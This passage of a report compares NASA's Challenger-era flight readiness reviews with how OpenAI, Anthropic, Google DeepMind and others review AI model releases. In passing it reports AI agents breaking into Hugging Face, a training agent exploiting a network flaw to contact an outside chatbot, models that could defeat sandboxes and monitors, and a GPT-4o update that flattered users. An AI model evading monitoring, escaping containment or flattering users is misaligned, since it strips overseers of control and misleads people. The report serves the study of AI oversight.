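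A public changelog repairs some of the damage. An investigator can compare the version in force on a given date with the next one and ask which models were in development at the time. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping old versions online and publishing any change by the date it takes effect. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a changelog, and one of its twelve entries records that OpenAI would now handle persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, outside the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for this unconvincing, but critics could see the change and quote the old threshold.

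But changelogs can give the least detail about the biggest changes. Anthropic explains the July 2026 revision in five numbered points, while the log entry for version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause, is two sentences and a link. The policy page has marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but none for versions 2.0 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, though, and Anthropic (2026) explained its thinking in a separate post.

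California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is subject to that duty, but the company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. The companies may therefore be able to change some of their most ambitious commitments without being legally required to explain why.

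### The case for flexibility

Developers argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that tests written early could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. Experience with the Shuttle gives their argument some support, since waiving a rule six times in a row does not make anyone safer and can teach people that the rule is a formality. Replacing a bad rule may be better than repeatedly granting exceptions to it.

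This is a good argument for changing rules, but not for losing track of what the old ones would have required. Six waivers in a row were also a warning, because anyone who had counted them could have asked why the same problem kept coming back. When a rule is amended instead, there are no waivers to count, so a recurring problem is harder to notice.

The argument that stopping alone achieves nothing is harder to answer. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, one company's pause may protect few people, and the company loses money and influence. Under pressure, the company might also abandon a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, in which case Anthropic's current wording is more honest.

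The argument for making safety commitments depend on competitors is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another model. It is much weaker for the danger of a developer's models acting autonomously, because another company's carelessness does not make those models any safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and stopping that test would have prevented the break-in whatever other companies were doing. Developers could therefore keep firm commitments on containing and monitoring their own models while making those on misuse depend on competitors. Anthropic's plans on monitoring go some way towards this, but its commitments that depend on competitors do not distinguish between the two dangers.

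Even an unconditional promise that a company might break has some value, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and requires an explanation. Developers could keep some of this benefit and still amend their rules if each changelog entry named any model, released or in development, that did not meet the old wording, and the person who accepted the difference. One such sentence about Anthropic's May 2025 amendment would have settled whether Opus 4 needed the change.

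## Review boards before a launch and before a model release

NASA checked each Shuttle launch against its safety rules in a flight readiness review (FRR), a chain of meetings that led from the contractors up to headquarters. During the review, each organisation signed a certification of flight readiness (CoFR), stating that its part was ready and listing any exceptions. AI developers have shorter review chains, and OpenAI's main review body can only advise.

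### From the contractor to the countdown

A program directive set the order of the steps, according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. NASA called the meeting held one day before launch "L-1".

| Step | What went in | Who could stop the launch | What paper came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor certification (Level IV) | The contractor's review of its own hardware | The contractor, by refusing to certify | A signed certificate |
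| Project review (Level III) | The contractor's certificate | The project manager | A signed endorsement |
| Program certification (Level II) | Statements that each part of the Shuttle had passed manufacture, assembly and testing | The program manager | The collected endorsements |
| Headquarters FRR (Level I), about two weeks before launch | Reports from the program, the NASA centers and senior contractors | The associate administrator for space flight | A directive declaring the mission ready, subject to any open work |
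| Mission Management Team, from 48 hours before launch until the crew left the Orbiter | Any new problem | The associate administrator or program manager, with the team's support | Meeting records |
| L-1 meeting | Open work, leftover FRR actions, anomalies and weather | The same officials | A record of what staff had closed |
| Final polls | Each participant's latest view | Anyone polled could object | Spoken answers |

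Marshall had more layers of review than the table shows. A NASA chart lists separate reviews by the contractor, the project, the Shuttle projects office and the center before anything went to Level II. The chairman of the contractor's review had to rank at least one level above the contractor's project manager. The project's board included senior people from engineering, quality assurance and safety. Members of the Shuttle projects office's board had to take part in every later review up to Level I. The headquarters review therefore included people who knew the hardware, but they had already accepted its problems at Marshall.

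### Mission 51-L, step by step

Challenger's last mission went through the whole sequence:

- **13 December 1985.** Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, scheduled the FRR for 15 January.
- **2 to 8 January 1986.** Officials at Kennedy, Johnson and Marshall issued instructions for the earlier steps.
- **9 January.** Joseph Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate for the boosters.
- **15 January.** Kilminster and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, signed the endorsement. The FRR took place the same day, as planned.
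- **23 January.** Moore declared 51-L ready to fly once staff had finished the open work and the FRR's remaining actions. This was also the day on which staff at Marshall mistakenly closed the O-ring problem in their tracking system.
- **25 January.** The L-1 meeting recorded that all the FRR's actions were complete. Nobody raised a technical problem, and the only remaining issue was the weather.
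- **27 January.** At 12:36 p.m. the Mission Management Team called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. It polled the relevant staff about trying again the next morning, and nobody reported a constraint on the boosters.

The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in any of the papers from these reviews, which were several inches thick. Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers apparently did not regard the problem as critical. They believed that the joints had ample margin as long as technicians did the leak check at 200 pounds per square inch.

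A CoFR has room for exceptions, but people list only the issues they think are unresolved. Marshall had accepted the O-ring risk and considered the question settled, so the problem dropped out of the reviews. To learn of it, Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, would have needed a list of accepted risks at every review, whether or not anyone below them was still worried.

They could have learned of the problem in two other ways. Engineers from Thiokol and Marshall tested the joint during 1985, and some were increasingly alarmed, but their group did not report to Level II. Each FRR also examined anomalies from earlier flights. That part of the 51-L review reached Levels I and II, but it omitted the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the FRR record on the O-rings "went all the way to the L-1 review". He may have been thinking of earlier missions, since the review for 51-F had discussed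 the damage on 51-B.

The Mission Management Team met again at 2 p.m. on 27 January and discussed the cold. Forecasters expected about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C). The team considered the water drains, the fire suppression system and the water in the emergency eye-wash stations, and decided to turn on heaters in the Orbiter. Nobody mentioned the boosters' O-rings. The team decided to continue the countdown and asked its members to call if a problem came up.

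One came up about half an hour later, when Robert Ebeling gathered Thiokol's engineers in Utah to discuss the forecast. By 5:45 p.m. they were on the phone telling Marshall's managers that they thought NASA should delay the launch and recommending that someone tell Aldrich. Judson Lovingood of Marshall also thought the matter should go up to Levels II and I. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he himself decided not to take it to Level II. All the formal reviews were over by then, so one official's judgment determined whether the program manager heard about the most serious objection to the launch.

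The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is probably true of Thiokol's objection the night before the launch, which was specific and came from the manufacturer. It is less certain for the history of O-ring damage, because Moore had already heard about some of it and had not stopped any flights.

### A readiness review that stopped a launch

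The same kind of review could work much better, as Kohut and Cohen's *Getting to “Yes”* shows with the 2009 mission STS-119. On the previous flight, in November 2008, a fragment had broken off a valve that controls the flow of hydrogen from a main engine. A loose fragment might puncture a hydrogen line, possibly with catastrophic results. NASA had only twelve of these valves certified for flight, and they had gone out of production years earlier.

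At the first FRR, on 3 February, engineers said they could not estimate how likely another break was. The second, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours and involved well over a hundred people. Some presentations still had "TBD" (to be determined) where a safety margin should have been. During the meeting, engineer Gene Grush took a phone call and then told the room that one test program had fired particles that were too soft, so its reassuring results could no longer be considered conservative.

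Managers wanted to launch by the middle of March to avoid a clash with a Russian flight to the International Space Station. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, described what a delay would do to the schedule, which some participants took as pressure. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer before polling them. The engineering and safety organisations and some center directors said they did not have good enough reasons to fly, and the launch did not go ahead. Engineers then found a way to detect cracks without polishing the valves, since polishing would have voided the valves' certification. The third FRR approved the flight on 6 March, and Discovery launched on 15 March and completed its mission.

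Kohut and Cohen's account appeared in a NASA magazine and presents the episode as evidence that the process worked, but the basic facts support that reading. The valve was easier for the board to act on than the O-rings, because everyone at the review agreed that it was an open problem. STS-119 shows that a board can turn down a launch when its members recognize what they don't know, but not that it would have caught a risk that a project office had already judged acceptable.

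### How NASA certifies flights now

Now that NASA buys flights to the space station from private companies, each company certifies its own spacecraft and NASA decides whether the evidence meets its requirements (*Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan*, 2021). The certification covers the design, the vehicle as built, operations and program management. If the spacecraft doesn't meet the requirements, NASA withholds the Certification of Flight Readiness.

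Each NASA office signs a statement about its own tasks. The Commercial Crew Program, the space station program, the technical authorities and the managers of flight operations then make a joint recommendation to the agency's leaders. Technical authorities are the engineers and safety officers who judge requirements independently of the program. Their role addresses a weakness of the 1986 boards. The plan also has procedures for exceptions and formal dissents.

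Every requirement has an individual owner at NASA, who recommends whether to close it and presents the reasons and any residual risk to a board. How closely NASA examines a system depends on how new, complex or failure-prone it is and how good the company's own reviews are. NASA also considers whether the company's structure provides "healthy tension" between its parts. It reviews the company's evidence for low-risk items and does an independent analysis for the riskiest.

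The plan also includes a return readiness review before the crew comes home. The Shuttle's Mission Management Team stayed on duty until after landing, but a separate review requires someone to certify the spacecraft again after it has been in use. NASA also uses an agency-level review for its Space Launch System rocket, including for the Artemis II crew's flight around the Moon in 2026.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

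Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a review starts when a planned deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. This applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to major new agents even if only staff will use them, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) rules on doubtful cases. The review then has four stages:

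1. The SAG receives the Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research.
2. If the model needs safeguards, the SAG also receives the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any residual risk.
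4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The SAG has no veto and, according to the framework, cannot "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. If Thiokol had refused to certify its motors, Mulloy would have had no certificate to endorse. At OpenAI, by contrast, the same person receives the SAG's recommendation whether or not it is favourable, and can overrule it.

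NASA's arrangement in 1986 was not much more independent. Moore also made the final decision at the FRR, and the people around him mostly came from the program or its contractors. OpenAI's rule has the advantage of making one person responsible for accepting the risk, but that person also runs the business that profits from the release. The board is the only body in the chain that can overrule the chief executive, and the framework does not require the board's committee to approve anything beforehand. Reversing a release would not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

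OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A worried researcher might learn from the summary what the group concluded and whether the tests covered a known problem.

The framework has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. This is the closest equivalent of the calls on the night before Challenger's launch. Like those calls, it fails if nobody decides that the problem is urgent enough to pass on.

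Outsiders cannot follow an OpenAI model through these stages as they can follow 51-L. OpenAI announced Astra's release only two days after rating the model Critical. Under the framework, the SAG should have assessed Astra's capabilities and safeguards and made a recommendation before leadership decided. OpenAI does not appear to have published the dates of any of these steps.

### Reviews before staff use and during training

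A launch review is too late for some AI risks, since a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's November 2026 post on managing frontier risk describes three stages for a model, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

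The move to internal deployment matters because the model leaves its isolated environment and may gain access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before the move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. They also replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a mandatory alignment test for Astra before broader staff use.

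Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes a system card, and outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model. This review resembles the way the FRR examines anomalies from earlier flights, and it would fail in the same way if someone had already dismissed the important alerts.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the post, the SAG "may" check the decision at each stage, so it is unclear whether the SAG has to review every move into staff use. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. NASA's directive showed managers which organisation had to certify what, whereas OpenAI's public description does not specify who signs off at each stage.

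The research stage has the weakest gate, because training happens before the first of these moves. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

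On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI published early guidelines on safety cases for training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this method, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. They would move the review to the training stage, where the danger now begins.

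By signing the CoFR, Thiokol stated that its hardware was ready and that its design and performance were up to standard. A safety case would have had to explain why the joint would seal and under what conditions, which might have led someone to ask about the cold. But the retention rationale of 1982 was already a small safety case for the joint, and it left out temperature, so a written argument helps only if someone with the power to reject it looks for such gaps.

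OpenAI's reviews also continue after release. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must reassess models subject to European law if something seriously undermines the case for accepting their risks. The company also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When new versions come out every few weeks, that exemption could apply often, even though customers may keep using the old model.

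### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A review board depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards. OpenAI denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

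Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and they differ mainly on whether this still counts as a team. In the original article, written before OpenAI responded, Constantin argued that nobody now had a full view of the dangers. That claim is too strong if the leaders share a manager and the SAG sees all their reports.

Still, splitting the work by subject is also risky because the dangers overlap. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model good enough at hacking to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A biology specialist might rely on a monitor that a cybersecurity specialist knows the model can defeat. In 1985 Level II was supposed to catch such problems across the Shuttle, but it had stopped receiving the detailed reports. OpenAI may have the same problem, depending on what Jain and the SAG receive, which the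 company has not made public.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a procedure similar to OpenAI's. Staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model could go ahead. This gave a safety official a formal share in the decision, whereas OpenAI's SAG can only recommend.

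Since February 2026, Anthropic's main review document has been the periodic Risk Report. It can cover the company's models and safeguards together, but Anthropic does not publish one with each release, so outsiders have to rely on the system cards for individual models.

Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring a certificate. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) needs a safety case. Google DeepMind can release the model generally only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework lists several councils that might do this but doesn't specify which one will review a given model. A refusal would block the release under the company's own rules, although all the councils are part of Google.

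In the policies METR compared, developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. NASA's experience suggests that this oversight should take place before the decision and also cover the risks that the project's managers consider settled.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before either company deployed them. In principle, the board was a stronger check than the SAG because each company could question the other's plans.

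The best-known case is a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

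The journalist Keach Hagey describes the second case in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She writes that Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had cleared three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The safety board's minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot check this account.

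People were still arguing about whether an approval from the Deployment Safety Board existed. For 51-L, the Commission could establish that Kilminster had certified the boosters on 9 January and that Moore had declared the mission ready on 23 January, so it could ask why they had done so.

### The boards compared

| Body | Trigger | Membership | Veto | Minutes or other record | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
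| NASA Level I FRR, 1986 | Every Shuttle mission | Headquarters, program and center managers, with contractors | The chair decided | Certificates, briefing papers and a directive | After the accident |
| NASA Commercial Crew review | Every crewed flight to the space station | Program managers, technical authorities and agency leaders | NASA can withhold the CoFR | Signed statements | The plan is public |
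| OpenAI's SAG | A deployment that could reach a threshold, unless an existing report covers it | Company leaders appointed by the leadership | None | Reports, decision and reasoning | Results and reasoning for major releases, sometimes redacted |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee can choose to review a decision | Members of the board | The full board can reverse a decision | Not specified in the framework | Not required by the framework |
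| Anthropic, May 2025 procedure | A model that needs a capability assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They decide | Capability and safeguards reports | Main findings |
| Google DeepMind's councils | A model that reaches a critical capability level | Internal; the framework gives no names | Yes, for general release | A safety case | Not required by the framework |
| Deployment Safety Board | The most capable models of Microsoft and OpenAI | Both companies | Yes, in principle | None public | None |

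## AI releases decided informally

Every Shuttle mission went through a flight readiness review, whatever NASA called the flight. AI developers decide how much review each product needs, and their decision can depend on whether they call it a preview, a minor update or a frontier model. Several releases since 2022 received less scrutiny, or less public documentation, than their importance seems to warrant. The evidence ranges from OpenAI's own account of a mistake to anonymous remarks in newspapers.

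### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. Helen Toner, then a director of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, later said the board had no warning. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast, according to Fortune (2024). Daily Journal reports that she repeated this under oath in a video deposition, which jurors saw in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

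Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner's side lost the fight over Sam Altman's job, defended the company in 2024. They said that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been out for eight months when ChatGPT launched, that ChatGPT was only a research project, and that its commercial success was unforeseeable. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports no denial from them that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. They also cited an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which analysed more than 30,000 documents. The investigation examined why the board fired Altman in 2023, so its conclusions do not settle what directors knew in November 2022.

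Toner's claim is probably true, but its importance is less clear. ChatGPT gave the general public an easy way to use a model that had mostly interested programmers, and OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework treats a big change in access as a possible reason for a new review. But GPT-3.5 would probably have been far below today's capability thresholds, so the review might have been short. There seems to be no public record of who approved the launch.

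Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a more serious allegation at the same trial. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer contended that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Murati and Musk both now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but she was in a position to know and was under oath. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not show whether Murati was right.

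### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to a report carried by the Sun Journal, the launch was the company's first major opportunity to use its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises reporting by The Washington Post. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed up the tests and meet a launch date set by the leadership. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

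OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful for employees. Futurism reports that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post there had been enough time. The strongest criticism and part of the defence therefore both come from people whom outsiders can't question. The critics had also expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was narrower than it may sound.

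Tests can be more than a formality even when the launch date is set before them. NASA scheduled Shuttle launches well before their readiness reviews, and it still postponed STS-119. GPT-4o passed its tests, so its launch doesn't show whether a bad result would have moved the date. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after people started using the model.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

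OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and had still published no safety report by the next morning. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison noted that people had already been using the model for two weeks under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

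OpenAI had an argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, since it was working on more capable models at the time. But the standard for "frontier" had moved since the previous year, when GPT-4o was new enough to need the full framework. OpenAI reported on its launch page that paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80 percent of the time. It could release this more capable successor without a system card because the company's best models had moved further ahead.

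Some safety results for GPT-4.1 appeared in May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on resisting jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same ability, where it did worse than o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. The results suggest that OpenAI had tested the model, but by then customers had been building products with it for a month.

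Google had done something similar a few weeks earlier, in late March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It advertised the model as its most capable. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the US government in 2023 and again at an international summit in 2024.

Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". This followed from Google's practice, described in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), of publishing technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, but British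 lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an August letter quoted by Fortune (2025).

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, objected that without a model card nobody outside Google could know whether the company had done any safety evaluations. That was true for about three weeks, until Google published the card, which suggests that it had done them. But people who used Gemini in early April faced the same risks whether Google called the model experimental or finished.

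### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small change in its personality could affect many conversations.

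OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update passed review.

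The problem arose because OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them alone. The update added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. Together, the changes also weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

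Before the launch, staff used four kinds of check:

- **Automated tests** of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts existed, but OpenAI used them more to track progress than to stop releases.
- **A trial with a small number of users**, who seemed to like the new version.
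- **Hands-on sessions by experienced staff**, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague sense of unease. It went with the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

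The groups that held back STS-119 wanted good enough reasons to fly, while OpenAI asked whether its testers' impressions were a good enough reason to hold the update back. This put the burden of proof on the people with doubts. The testers' warning was hard to act on because they were more worried about tone and style, and no one had explicitly named sycophancy. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had named both the part and the temperature that concerned them. It would help to know how often testers feel that a model is slightly off, because OpenAI had some excuse for discounting that feeling if they have it before most updates, including harmless ones.

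OpenAI's account describes the choice, the evidence on each side and the reason for the decision, which is more than outsiders know about the other releases. However, the company wrote the account after the update had failed, and it says only that "we" decided, without indicating whether that was one manager or a committee.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations.

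These are sensible changes, and the commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence deals directly with what went wrong. Outsiders can't easily check that commitment, though, because they wouldn't see a blocked launch. The promise to announce changes is a little easier to test. OpenAI publishes notes on new models and updates, and a user who noticed an abrupt change in ChatGPT could look for an entry. If there were none, the user still could not be sure that OpenAI had changed anything.

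### How a label determines the review

The labels in these cases did different jobs, and some have since lost part of their force:

| Label | Example | What the developer skipped or postponed | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview or experimental | ChatGPT; Gemini 2.5 Pro | Telling the board; a full report at launch | OpenAI has published system cards for some previews |
| Not a frontier model | GPT-4.1 | The system card | The Preparedness Framework still applies to "frontier" models |
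| Minor update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | The announcement; any test for sycophancy | OpenAI's legal framework allows "lighter-touch" tests of updated models |
| Internal | The agents that broke into Hugging Face | Some monitoring | OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use "in some cases" |

Developers need some distinction of this kind. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and putting each through everything it does for a new model would have taken time that its safety staff needed for other work. But the company that wants to release the product also chooses the label, and it usually publishes no reasons. The Shuttle's outdated 1R rating could also stop readers from looking further, but investigators could check that rating against a file, while for GPT-4.1 the public has only one sentence from a spokesperson.

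### Whether the labels still work

At OpenAI, calling a model a "preview" no longer reliably means releasing it without a system card, and this was already true before the latest laws. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* accompanied a "research preview" in February 2025, two months before the company released GPT-4.1 without a card. OpenAI also published a card for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Google seems to have kept the distinction for longer. In a footnote to *Model cards*, a list with entries from as late as September 2025, Google DeepMind explains that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

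Disputes in 2026 have been more about which rules a documented model has to meet. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, along with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the wording in the system card, where it wrote that a High rating alone did not trigger the safeguards. OpenAI therefore used the same document to report on the model and to explain the rule in a way that the model satisfied.

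*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made a broader complaint in September. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

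The omission matters most for loss of control, which has no category of its own in the Preparedness Framework and which OpenAI's rogue agents had just made a practical concern. It matters little for cyberattacks, where the two frameworks nearly match, or for harmful manipulation, which has no tiers yet. OpenAI may have a defence, because it promises in its legal framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", but it did not give Fortune that explanation. A company with two overlapping frameworks can assess a model thoroughly under one and leave a question from the other unanswered.

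The label "internal" is still the one most likely to exempt a model from formal review. OpenAI's legal framework applies the company's assessments to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By late August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November OpenAI described a safety review for models entering staff use, which should narrow the gap if the company applies it to upgraded models as well as new ones.

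A developer can also publish no system card and offer no label as an excuse. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI said it had tested the model but gave no details. A year later, its successor company launched Grok 4.5 without a card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 — Without a Model Card* (Park, 2026). That article appears to be automated and covers only the launch, so it is weak evidence that the company never published one.

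### Releases that developers held back

Developers have also limited or slowed releases in 2026, mostly over concerns about hacking. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then to some 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to vetted defenders. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, and when it released the model in September, it withheld the most powerful cyber tools from ordinary users.

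These cases are evidence against the idea that developers always find a label that lets them go ahead with a release. The companies described a specific danger and lost customers by withholding access, at least for a while. Hacking skill is fairly easy to measure, which probably helped. Testers can observe whether a model breaks out of a browser's sandbox, while the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling to report.

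Some of the pressure to wait may also have come from outside the companies. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 became generally available, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If officials decide that in private conversations, a developer's review files will show only part of how the release was decided.

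## Named signatures and personal accountability

Outsiders rarely know who approved an AI release, but signed documents show who approved Challenger's boosters. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, signed for them three times in January 1986. He signed the company's certificate on 9 January and, with Lawrence Mulloy of Marshall, the endorsement on 15 January. Late on 27 January, against his engineers' advice, he signed a one-page fax recommending a launch in the cold.

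### What a signature stood for

A contractor's manager who signed a certificate vouched for hardware that NASA had already questioned him about in detail. Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project under Kilminster, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had to explain every major defect to Marshall and justify flying with it. Marshall questioned him even about small problems, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part cured. He also chaired a board that reviewed flaws in Criticality 1 hardware, and he had to sign for each flaw before the hardware could fly.

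Those signatures mainly covered hardware that departed from the design. The booster joint's problem was the design itself, which NASA had accepted in 1983. Neither of the January certificates mentioned the O-rings.

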